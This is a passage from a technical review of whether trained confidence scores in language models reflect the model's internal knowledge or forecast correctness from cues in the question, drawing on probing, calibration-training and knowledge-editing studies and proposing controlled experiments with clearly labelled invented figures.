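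A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 methods for detecting false answers. On one popular benchmark, a score based only on the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98, because the benchmark puts both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt. On HaluBench, where the answers are freely generated text, the same score was no better than chance, while two trained probes reached about 0.91. They treat the probes' result as a genuine internal signal. But their text score doesn't use the question, and HaluBench mixes questions from several domains, so part of the 0.91 could come from the probes detecting the domain.

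The outsider can also use the model's track record. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence by retrieving a model's past attempts at similar tasks. These estimates beat the model's verbalized confidence by 0.08 in AUROC, and by 0.05 with question difficulty held constant. The retrieval also draws on the model's own reflections and stated confidence, so the method isn't fully external to the model. Still, the result suggests that a score can be specific to one model and beat a difficulty baseline without access to that model's activations.

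### What graded answers teach a scorer

Kapoor and colleagues studied trained scores directly in 2024, using two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, and their chat versions, all now several generations old. They collected about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with and without answer choices. One scorer was a probe on the last layer's activations, with the model frozen. The best scorer came from fine-tuning the model itself to rate answers in the P(True) format. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model cut ECE from 30% to 11% but raised AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.72.

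Training the scorer on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training it on 20,000. A model can't learn much about 57 subjects from so few examples, so the scorer must rely mainly on what the model had already learned. That could be the facts needed to check an answer or which kinds of question are hard.

The scorer did about equally well across groups of subjects, although its training data contained almost no social science. It also kept most of its performance when the questions switched between multiple choice and open answers. A scorer that had only learned the average accuracy for each subject would have no basis for predictions about subjects missing from its training data, so this is evidence against that explanation. The scorer could still be predicting correctness from the difficulty of each question.

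It also gave lower scores to questions with no definite answer, which came from the SelfAware dataset. Seo and colleagues criticize SelfAware because its labels don't depend on who is answering. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable whichever model or person is asked, so a model needs only reading comprehension to recognize it as unanswerable.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the possible mechanisms with the example of Alice, a friend who dabbles in many languages. Someone who speaks only English could predict her mistakes by recognizing which language she is speaking and looking up her error rate in that language in a spreadsheet, which corresponds to topic forecasting. Someone who had learned the languages could hear the mistakes, which corresponds to answer checking.

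To separate the two, they replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original answers' labels. The labels no longer depended on the answers shown, so the scorer could learn only which questions tended to have correct original answers. It did about as well as the probe but clearly worse than a scorer trained on the original answers.

The question alone therefore accounts for much of a trained score's predictive power, but not all of it. The scorer trained on real answers probably compared them with information stored in the model, although the length or form of an answer can also predict whether it is right.

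A scorer that forecasts from the question alone may still use private information as well as public cues. The scorer is a language model, and when it reads a question about the Treaty of Kanagawa, its activations may already differ depending on whether it has stored the date. A scorer trained on swapped answers could have learned to use that difference, so the swap doesn't show whether its forecasts rely on public or private information.

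Their embedding experiment does remove the model's state. Classifiers trained on generic sentence embeddings from sBERT and OpenAI did about as well as the probe on the frozen activations of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, so whatever that probe detected could have come from the text. But the probe may have missed something because it used only the last layer, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu note that final layers mostly serve to predict the next token.

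The scorer that adjusted the model beat both the embeddings and the probe by a wide margin. Answer checking would be enough to explain this, since it takes factual knowledge that a sentence embedding mostly lacks. The finding that Mistral could learn to score Llama's answers also supports this explanation.

Users probably couldn't tell whether a confidence score reflected the model's internal state or only the question's topic. When Kapoor and colleagues had 181 people take a multiple-choice exam with Mistral's help, the participants took informative confidence scores into account and generally disregarded random ones. They would presumably have trusted a well-calibrated forecast based on topic too.

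### Tracing scores back to training text

Another approach is to look for the training texts that shaped a score. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) did this for prompted confidence in models with public training data. For each test question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave. They then compared each text's gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters, with the gradient of the test case. A text counts as influential if the two gradients point in much the same direction.

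Their measure is the number of comparisons in which texts about the subject had more influence than generic texts about confidence, divided by the number in which they had less. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B. For the larger OLMo2-13B it was 0.78, which means the generic texts more often had the greater influence. Xia (2026), in *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, concludes that models may learn verbalized confidence from linguistic patterns, not from evidence about the content.

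That would count against the self-report reading, but the evidence is thin. Searching by shared words misses relevant texts that are worded differently. More seriously, the gradient for the test case covers the question, the answer and the request as well as the number, and leaving the number out hardly changes the result (0.75 instead of 0.78 for OLMo2-13B). Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the method mostly traces the question, the answer and the request.

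Even a perfect trace would not settle the main question. A model could learn from generic text how people write probabilities and still base the number on how firmly it has memorized the fact. These models also had no confidence training, which, unlike generic text, provides labels that connect the number to correctness.

Xia also tested a trained scorer, a separate classifier that reads the question and the answer. Its scores distinguished poorly between answers with different meanings. If a scorer gives similar scores to different answers, those scores depend mostly on the question.

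### When the cue and the state agree

Someone who thinks trained confidence scores report a model's internal state can object that strong question-only baselines are to be expected, because a cue such as how famous a name is also predicts whether the model has stored the fact.

The objection is sound, and an invented example shows how far it applies. A model answers 500 questions about famous people and 500 about obscure ones. It has stored the fact for 450 of the famous people and 50 of the obscure ones, and it gets 90% of stored facts right and 10% of the others. Its confidence score is high whenever it has stored the fact and low whenever it hasn't. This score has an AUROC of 0.90, while a baseline that recognizes only fame has 0.82. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.08 to attribute to the model's state. The question therefore seems to account for 0.32 of the score's 0.40 advantage over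 chance, or 80%, although the score doesn't use fame.

The subtraction gives this result because it credits the question with everything the cue and the state have in common. If we started with the state instead, adding fame would improve nothing and the question would get no credit. Seo and colleagues present the AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides credit among contributors. A full Shapley analysis averages over both orders, and here it would credit the state with 0.24 and the question with 0.16. That is fairer, but it still only describes which information predicts the label and doesn't show what the score uses.

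Real data can hide a difference in the same way. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of predictor on trivia questions, one using OpenAI's embeddings of the question and one using the model's activations before it answered. When the questions asked which country a city is in, the activations did better for all six models. For Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.88 with activations and 0.71 with embeddings. Testing only on further trivia questions would have missed this advantage, because the embeddings did better there for five of the six models.

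Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues infer that the activations contain a signal of competence that isn't in the question. That may be right, but the activations could also encode a city's fame better than the embeddings do. Their activation predictor was also the simpler of the two, which can help a method generalize to new questions.

A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Once the question alone gives an AUROC of 0.82, we would expect a trained score to reach 0.82 under either reading, so reaching it no longer supports self-report. It doesn't count against self-report either, because the model in the example does report its own state and the baseline is just as strong. The informative questions are those where fame is a misleading cue to whether the model has stored the facts, and the example has only 100 of them in 1,000. Fifty are about famous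 people whose facts the model hasn't stored, so a self-report would be low and a forecast from fame high. The other 50 are about obscure people whose facts it has stored, and the two scores would be reversed.

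## Changing the knowledge, the answer or the labels while the question stays the same

Few questions can distinguish a self-report from a forecast, because cues such as fame usually go together with knowledge. An experimenter can instead keep the question the same and change the model's knowledge, the answer or the labels. The cues in the question then stay constant, so they can't explain any change in the score.

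An experimenter can keep the question the same and change what the model knows, which answer it gives, or which labels its confidence scores were trained on. The results should differ depending on whether the scores report the model's internal state or predict correctness labels.

| What changes | Self-report | Forecast from the question | Answer checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gains or loses the fact | Score moves with the fact | Score stays the same | Score moves, but only if the model sees an answer to check |
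| The model gives a different answer | Score moves if one answer came from a firm memory and the other from a guess | Score stays the same | Score moves |
| The training labels record the model's own confidence, not correctness | Score changes little, if correctness labels had already taught the model to read that confidence | Score changes wherever the question's cues predict confidence and correctness differently | Score depends less on checking |

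A model that learns a new fact also gets better at checking answers about it. Changing what a model knows therefore distinguishes self-report from answer checking only when the model gives its score before it sees any answer, as with P(IK).

### Adding sources and hints to the prompt

Kadavath and colleagues ran early versions of these tests in 2022 on Anthropic's models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. They trained P(IK) on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The score ranked new trivia questions well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but transferred unevenly to other tasks: 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing short programs, 0.62 for school mathematics problems and 0.61 for guessing a missing word in a story. The arithmetic result is impressive for a score trained on trivia, though the size of the numbers in a sum indicates how hard it is.

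*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also tested how giving the model relevant text changes P(IK), its predicted probability that it knows the answer. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) across TriviaQA, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

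The training questions came without articles, so the model can't have learned from the labels that an article makes a right answer likely. Kadavath and colleagues take the result as a hint that models use stored memories and information in the prompt in related ways.

But an article in the prompt is also a visible cue. Any reader can see that it contains the answer, and would also raise their estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly. The model had also seen plenty of ordinary text in which a passage comes before questions about it. The experiment changed the public information, so it can't show that the score follows private information.

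A second experiment rules out the simplest explanation, that any extra text raises the score. Kadavath and colleagues added hints to school mathematics problems. P(IK) generally rose as they included more of a correct worked solution, and fell when the hints came from a different problem. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the model, but produced lower scores than correct hints. The model has to follow the reasoning to tell a good hint from a bad one, which is closer to checking an answer than to reporting on its memory.

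### Two models that know different things

Kadavath and colleagues noticed that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Model A's pretraining covered a high-quality dataset four times, while Model B's covered it once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly.

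In the test set, 650 questions had a right answer from A only and 826 from B only.

| Average P(IK) | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident than the other about the questions it alone got right. If both scores measured only general difficulty, the two models would have the same averages within each column. However, the gaps are small, 5 to 7 percentage points.

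Predicting correctness from a question's topic could produce gaps of this size. If the web text had made B better at sport questions, more of its answers to them would have been labelled correct, and B could have learned to give sport questions higher scores without detecting whether it knew any particular answer.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained both models on A's labels and, separately, both on B's, which deals with this objection. When the labels are the same, both scorers can learn the same topic averages, and only the starting model differs. For B's labels, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For A's labels, both starting models gave 0.863. B may be a slightly better scorer overall. Assuming it is, and that both models benefit equally from predicting themselves, that benefit is about 0.013. This is weak evidence for private information, and it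 comes from one pair of models.

### Teaching, editing and removing facts

Adding knowledge without changing the prompt requires changing the model itself. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, come closest to doing this with a trained self-report. They taught a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, half of the question-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a dataset about invented events. Its accuracy on the dataset rose from 1% to 52%. They then used only real trivia to train it to answer yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer to a question.

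In this second stage, they made many slightly altered copies of the model. Each copy got one point for a right answer and another for a yes or no that correctly indicated whether its answer was right. They then shifted the model toward the copies with the most points. The model answered the original question and the yes-or-no question in separate conversations, so it couldn't check an answer it had already written.

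They measured the result as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where the hit rate is how often the model says yes about questions it gets right, the false alarm rate is how often it says yes about questions it gets wrong, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Zero is chance. On real trivia, the trained model said yes to 58% of the questions it got right and 23% of those it got wrong, for a d′ of 0.93.

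On the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Nobody in these events is famous, and the model had never practised the yes-or-no question on them. Park and colleagues conclude that the model's self-reports draw on its internal state.

Their other figures make this less convincing. The model's "yes" or "no" matched whether its answer was correct on 49% of questions, down from 54%, while 51% of its answers were right. A model that always output "no" would also match on 49%, the share of answers that were wrong. If all these figures describe the same questions, the model must have output "yes" on fewer than 3% of them. In principle d′ accounts for a bias toward "no", but the estimate is fragile with so few "yes" responses.

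The experiment also compares different questions within one model, rather than the same question with and without the fact. The model had practised the wording of the questions it was taught, so it may have said yes because it recognized the wording, whether or not it could retrieve the answer.

Most research on changing single facts uses model editing, which makes a model give a new answer without retraining it from scratch. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) edited ten models with three methods. In one example, they made a model state that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. They counted the new answers as correct and compared each model's accuracy with the probability it gave its answers. On reworded prompts, the two methods that reliably worked usually left the models underconfident, because accuracy rose more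 than probability did. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, so nothing raises its probability further to match the accuracy. One of the two methods puts the new fact in the prompt, where it is a visible cue like the Wikipedia article.

Editing a model may not give it knowledge in the usual sense. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models completed a sentence with the new fact but did much worse when asked to judge whether the same fact was true or false. *CaseEdit* (2025) reports that a single edit moved a model's probability to the new answer, but further edits to other facts made the model less certain of it. If a confidence score stayed low after an edit, it might be an accurate report of a shallow change.

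*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) defines a fact as successfully removed when the model is as uncertain about the answer as a model that never saw the fact. But it also counts refusal to answer as a sign of success. A model could learn to refuse every question about some person while still holding the facts, and a low confidence score would then come from the person's name, a public cue.

None of these editing and unlearning studies tests a trained score. Those that measure confidence compute it from the probabilities of possible answers. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses 400 labelled facts to rescale those probabilities, which cuts one model's ECE from 0.144 to 0.062 but does not train the model to recognise when it is right. Nobody seems to have trained a numerical confidence score on correctness labels, added or removed a fact, and then measured the score again on the same question.

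### A right and a wrong answer to one question

When the model answers the same question several times, some attempts may be right and others wrong. Comparing these attempts at test time doesn't require retraining, unlike the related method of Kapoor and colleagues, who swapped the answers in a scorer's training data.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies this comparison to probes. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through its 48 layers four times. The model solved artificial logic puzzles, and the probe's task was to predict from the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether the model would reach the right answer.

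The early cutoff is essential because without it a probe could succeed by checking a conclusion the model had already stated. An earlier version of the test used everything up to the line where the model gives its final answer, and 56% of the answers had stated the correct conclusion by then. The new version excludes attempts that a detector flags as having stated an answer within the first 48 tokens.

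As noted earlier, the activations added little across different questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They appear more useful for comparing attempts at the same question. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time. A baseline of token probabilities and facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it needs, did so 52% of the time. Difficulty can't explain the probe's success, because both attempts in a pair are at the same puzzle.

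The probe's ability to pick the right attempt is probably explained by how soon the model settles on an answer. In 78% of the 237 available pairs, the wrong attempt reached its answer first. The probe picked the right attempt in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others. It seems to detect attempts in which the model settles too early on a wrong answer. A classifier that reads only the words does just as well, so the signal is available in the text. The probe may not generalize, since it picked the right attempt in 53% of pairs on school mathematics problems and in 57% with a sibling model, neither clearly better than chance.

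These are probes, and the experiments don't show that the model uses the information they detect. To repeat the comparison with a trained score, the experimenter would have to read the score partway through the reasoning. P(IK) wouldn't work because it depends only on the question, so it would be the same for both attempts. A score read after the answer wouldn't work either, because the model could check what it had written.

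### Training on the model's own confidence

If training on correctness labels teaches a model to read its own internal state, training on labels taken directly from that state should teach it much the same thing. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tested this with abstention, where the model declines to answer instead of giving a confidence score.

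Six small open models each answered 700 factual questions, and the researchers recorded the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. They trained each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions whose answers had the lowest averages, and to repeat its own answer to the rest, right or wrong. This procedure uses no correctness labels. A comparison version used them to train the model to abstain wherever its original answer had been wrong. The researchers then set the threshold of the label-free version so that both versions answered about the same share of 700 new questions, none of which involved a person or thing from the training questions.

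| Share of given answers that were wrong | Before training | Trained on correctness | Trained on own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71% | 40% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% | 21% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76% | 32% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66% | 22% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 21% | 18% |

The two kinds of labels gave similar results on every model, with differences within the margin of error. Asaria and colleagues describe this as a failure to detect a difference, not proof that the methods are equivalent. They trained each version only once, and the label-free models answered only 8% to 38% of the questions. Where the two versions answered slightly different shares of the questions, the difference tended to favour the label-free one.

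Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, offer a possible reason for the similarity. They trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On medical topics absent from training, one model's score correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy but at 0.94 with its output consistency, a measure of how strongly its probability concentrates on one option. The model had apparently learned from correctness labels to estimate this consistency, which is close to the label-free method's target. On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, the score followed accuracy more closely.

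However, the similarity doesn't establish the self-report reading. Low log-probabilities and wrong answers are both more common for obscure names. In Asaria and colleagues' data, the error rate for the least popular quarter of subjects was about two to three times that for the most popular quarter. A model could learn from either set of labels to output "I'm not sure" for obscure-looking names. Even when the labels are computed from the model's internal state, the model may predict them from surface cues without using that state, just as it can predict correctness.

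The informative questions are again those where the two labels disagree. Suppose a model is confidently wrong about most treaties. Correctness labels would teach it to abstain on treaties, while labels from its own confidence would teach it to keep answering. Asaria and colleagues don't report results separately for such questions, but they identify confident errors as the main kind their method misses. Wrong answers that the confidence signal failed to flag made up 36% of all items, at a threshold that evidently let the models answer far more questions than in the table.

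*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4.1-mini. One learned to state a confidence derived from its own consistency. The other learned to state the accuracy usually observed at that level of consistency, which corrects overconfidence. As long as higher consistency always maps to higher accuracy, both targets rank the questions identically. The correctness labels then adjust the scale of the scores without teaching the model which topics it is bad at, so a developer who wanted a score closer to self-report might prefer labels of this kind.

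### Two copies that differ in one fact

The cleanest test would compare confidence scores on identical text from two copies of a model that differ only in whether they store a given fact. If the scores differ, the text can't be the cause. Building such copies takes care, because teaching a model a fact can also raise or lower its confidence in general.

A crossover deals with that. The experimenter trains the confidence score first and then writes two sets of invented facts, A and B, alike in topic and wording. One copy learns set A, the other learns set B, and both then score every question. Invented results might look like this:

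| Average score | Copy that learned set A | Copy that learned set B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about set A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Questions about set B | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The copy that learned a set of facts gives it higher confidence scores than the other copy does, by 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B. The copy that learned A is also 0.10 more confident overall, which widens the gap for A and narrows the gap for B by that amount. Averaging the two gaps cancels this difference and gives 0.30, the effect of having learned the facts. If the scores were forecasts based only on the text, this average would be zero.

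The size of the effect also matters. If learning a set raises accuracy on it from 5% to 95%, an ideal score would rise by 0.90. A rise of 0.30 would mean that the score responds to the model's knowledge, but only a third as much as it should.

The model has to give its score before its answer. Otherwise, the copy that was taught the fact could check what it wrote. The invented facts must stay out of the confidence training so that the model can't memorize their labels. The experimenter should also confirm that each copy has learned its facts by rewording the questions and by testing whether it can tell true statements from false ones, which edited models often fail to do. The score should still work on ordinary trivia afterwards. Doing the confidence training last is risky. When Park and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement learning methods after teaching the invented events, the model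 forgot nearly all of the events before its self-reports improved.

The experiment also needs to control for familiarity. A copy that has learned who won an invented election has also seen the candidates' names many times, and may give a higher score just because the names are familiar. Researchers should therefore give the other copy equally long texts about the same election that leave out the winner. If the scores still differ, the difference comes from the missing fact rather than the names.

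A positive result would show that the score depends on information that isn't in the text. It wouldn't show where in the model that information sits, which researchers try to find by swapping activations between trials. A null result would be harder to interpret. Models may store facts from a short round of extra training differently from facts learned throughout pretraining, and the score could depend on the pretrained facts but not the newly trained ones. To rule that out, the experimenter could pretrain two models on data that differs only in the chosen facts. This would take far more compute, but the models would be much more closely matched than Kadavath and colleagues' models A and B, whose pretraining data differed in much more than a few facts.

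## Whether trained scores hold up on unfamiliar questions

Changing the test questions is easier than teaching a model new facts. A score that predicts correctness from topic or question type should fail on questions where those cues no longer predict correctness, while a score that depends on whether the model has stored the fact should keep working. Most papers on confidence training include some distribution shift, a change in topic, format or difficulty between training and test questions. But the old cues often still predict correctness after the shift, and in those cases either kind of score could produce a good result.

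### When a shift can separate the two readings

In the invented example of film and treaty questions, Scorer A uses only the topic, and outputs 0.9 for films and 0.3 for treaties because those were the model's accuracies. A new Scorer C outputs 0.9 if the model has stored the fact and 0.15 if it hasn't, regardless of topic. Suppose the model has stored the facts for all 500 film questions and for 100 of the 500 treaty questions. It answers 90% of questions correctly when it has stored the fact and 15% when it hasn't, so its accuracy is still 90% on films and 30% on treaties.

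A second test uses questions about films and treaties. The model has stored only 100 of the film facts but all 500 treaty facts, and the two accuracies swap.

| Measure | Scorer A, original test | Scorer C, original test | Scorer A, swapped test | Scorer C, swapped test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.51 | 0.105 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.875 | 0.19 | 0.875 |

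Scorer A's AUROC drops far below chance because most of the wrong answers are now about films and get the high score. Scorer C's results stay the same.

If the second test had used new films and treaties with the old accuracies, both scorers would have passed. A test on operas would make the topic averages useless, but a forecast from fame could still work, because questions about famous operas are easier than questions about obscure ones. A shift is therefore informative only about the public cues whose link to correctness it breaks or reverses. Even in the swapped test, fame still predicts correctness if the films are obscure and the treaties famous. The swapped test also can't rule out answer checking, because a model that checks answers against its stored facts does equally well on both tests.

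Failure after a shift can also be ambiguous. If the model's average accuracy changes, its scores may be too high or too low overall but still rank answers well. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports a similar result for a fake-news classifier. On new topics, its F1, a common measure of classification quality, fell from 0.99 to 0.81, but it kept much of its ability to rank articles. AUROC, which measures ranking, is therefore a better guide than ECE to what information a score uses.

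*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows how to build a test that reverses a cue. Its training set of restaurant reviews keeps only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't. The 4,279 test reviews have the opposite pattern, so a model that has learned to treat "ambiance" as a sign of a good review fails on them. A similar test for confidence scores would use famous subjects the model gets wrong and obscure ones it gets right. If the confidence training data were left unfiltered, the test would show what an ordinary trained score uses. The experimenter could also filter that data to keep only famous subjects the model gets right and obscure ones it gets wrong, to find out whether the model learns to rely on fame or on its own knowledge when the two agree perfectly.

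Published tests of trained scores mostly change the topic or format without reversing anything. This is true of two tests described earlier, in which Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) transferred unevenly from trivia to other tasks and Kapoor and colleagues' scorer worked across answer formats.

### GPT-3 and arithmetic

In the first well-known test of this kind, now mostly of historical interest, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, to attach a confidence to its answers to arithmetic questions. They wrote 21 types of task, with sub-tasks that varied the number of digits and the number format. The training questions used addition and subtraction. One test set used mainly multiplication and division, and the other had questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number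 smaller than 100".

The training labels were GPT-3's average accuracy on each sub-task:

label = share of GPT-3's answers in the sub-task that were right

GPT-3 correctly answered 51 when asked for 7 less than 58, but the confidence label used in training was 44% because it got most such questions wrong. That label depends only on what is visible in the question, so the training target was itself a forecast from surface cues. Li and colleagues, who developed ConfTuner, object that giving every question in a category the same label ignores differences in difficulty.

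Such labels can even penalize self-report. If GPT-3 gets one of two questions right, the label for both is 50%. A model whose internal state distinguished the right answer from the wrong one could output 100% and 0%, and training would penalize both scores even though they were accurate. Lin and colleagues noticed this problem and stopped training after about 2,700 examples, because beyond that point the scores kept moving closer to the labels without getting any better at predicting whether individual answers were right.

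The table gives the mean squared error between score and correctness, multiplied by 100. The last row follows from arithmetic, because a score of 50% is always off by 0.5, whether the answer is right or wrong.

| Score | Many right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Trained score, written as a number | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Trained score, written as a word | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Simple heuristics | 29.7 | 17.7 |
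| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 14.0 |
| True/false reply trained on correctness | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Best constant from the training set | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Always 50% | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The paper has two results tables with different figures for the trained score. An appendix shows that one table is for scores expressed as numbers and the other for scores expressed as words. Only the word scores are compared with the heuristics baseline, a small statistical model that predicts the same labels from the number of digits, the operation and how the numbers in the question are written. On questions with many right answers, the word scores barely beat this baseline (29.0 to 29.7, where lower is better), and both did worse than always saying 50%. The number scores did clearly better on those questions, but on multiplication and division they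 were no better than giving every question the same score.

Lin and colleagues conclude that these heuristics can't fully explain the trained score. That is true, but the heuristics are a weak baseline. A statistical model fitted to addition and subtraction can't learn how hard multiplication is, whereas GPT-3's training data included a great deal of text about arithmetic, from which it could have learned that multiplication is harder.

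Number length, the main cue to difficulty, also remained useful in multiplication and division, where longer numbers still make harder problems. It was less useful on questions with many right answers, because naming a number below 1,000 is no harder than naming one below 100. These questions were also much easier for GPT-3. Its median accuracy across sub-tasks was 65%, compared with 21% in training, and its confidence scores were too low. When Lin and colleagues trained it on multiplication and division instead, where it rarely did well, the number format's error on these questions rose from 22.0 to 36.3. They suspect that the model could only write percentages it had seen in training.

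"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" argues that GPT-3's confidence has an internal source, partly because the model needed so little training. With 50 labelled examples in the prompt and no training, GPT-3 came close to the trained version, and the paper infers that it already had features related to its uncertainty. GPT-3 must already have had some useful features, but features that track how hard a problem is would be enough to explain the result.

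### A calibration reward on new datasets

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method of Damani and colleagues, gives the model a reward of z − (c − z)², where z is the correctness label and c is the model's confidence. They prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability of being right. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they use a correctness label for each answer, so the model can earn more reward by using any information that separates right from wrong answers within a category.

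Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. To vary the uncertainty, they removed both of the paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions and one of them from another third. But any reader of the text can see that the evidence is missing. When asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the trained model wrote that the text didn't state it, guessed French and gave a confidence of 0.4.

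They tested the model on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. Most of the comparison scores below are for a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained only for correctness.

| Score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, asked for its confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
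| Probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separately trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward added afterwards | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, but the answer's probability was slightly better than RLCR at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69). On the other datasets, RLCR ranked answers best by a clear margin. A second version of the classifier, trained with squared error, reached 0.60.

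RLCR's AUROC on new questions was 0.80 when paragraphs had been removed, as in training, and 0.69 when all the evidence was present. The classifier's AUROC fell by the same amount, from 0.77 to 0.66, while that of the answer's probability rose from 0.61 to 0.72. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions also differ in difficulty, but it suggests that both trained scorers relied partly on signs that evidence was missing.

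Missing paragraphs can't explain the results on TriviaQA, where no question comes with any text. RLCR still had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.57 for the classifier, so it must have used something else. One clue is its answer to a question about who won an oceanography award in 2018. The model named someone, remarked that the person was not well known in the field, and gave a confidence of 0.25. It based that remark either on a public cue, the obscurity of the name, or on checking its answer. None of the six datasets makes obscure names more likely to be correct than well-known ones.

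ECE is misleading on some of these datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-only model stated 85% to 100% confidence for every answer and happened to be right 91% of the time. Its ECE was 0.09 and its AUROC was 0.50. Damani and colleagues call this good calibration spurious. RLCR had a better AUROC (0.73) but a worse ECE (0.30). Most of RLCR's calibration error must come from scores that were too low, because a model that is 91% accurate has little room to be overconfident.

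They also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often went above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, which means the model was too confident in answers that contradicted each other.

### Why RLCR transferred better than the classifier

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why trained scores might hold up on unfamiliar questions. First, the model writes about its uncertainty before it gives a number, which may improve the number. Second, the model's accuracy changes throughout reinforcement learning, and a score that has to keep adapting may become more robust. Third, the same model produces both the answer and the score, so the score can draw on representations the model formed while solving the problem. Only the third reason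 would favour the self-report reading, because the first two would apply equally well to a forecast from public cues.

The written analysis accounts for some of the improvement. When the researchers told the trained model to skip it, ECE on the other datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, still well below the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness.

Another comparison by Damani and colleagues is evidence that shared representations alone are not a sufficient explanation. They took the model already trained for correctness and trained it further with a calibration reward, applied only to its written analysis and its score. This model also judges its own answers and can use its own representations, yet its AUROC on the other datasets was 0.57, about the same as the separate classifier's. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point, or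 that learning to answer and learning to score reinforce each other. Both suggestions are about how training proceeds, not whether the model has access to an internal state.

The classifier also started from the same base model as RLCR, so the two were not fully independent. They differed in training method, written reasoning and the answers they scored, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using the same parameters to answer and to score. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a later method, DCPO, that applies the correctness reward only to the answer and the calibration reward only to the confidence score. Both rewards still update the same parameters, so DCPO can't isolate that effect either. A cleaner experiment would give two models the same reinforcement learning and the same room for written analysis, then have one score its own answers and the other score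 another model's.

### Later work on calibration rewards

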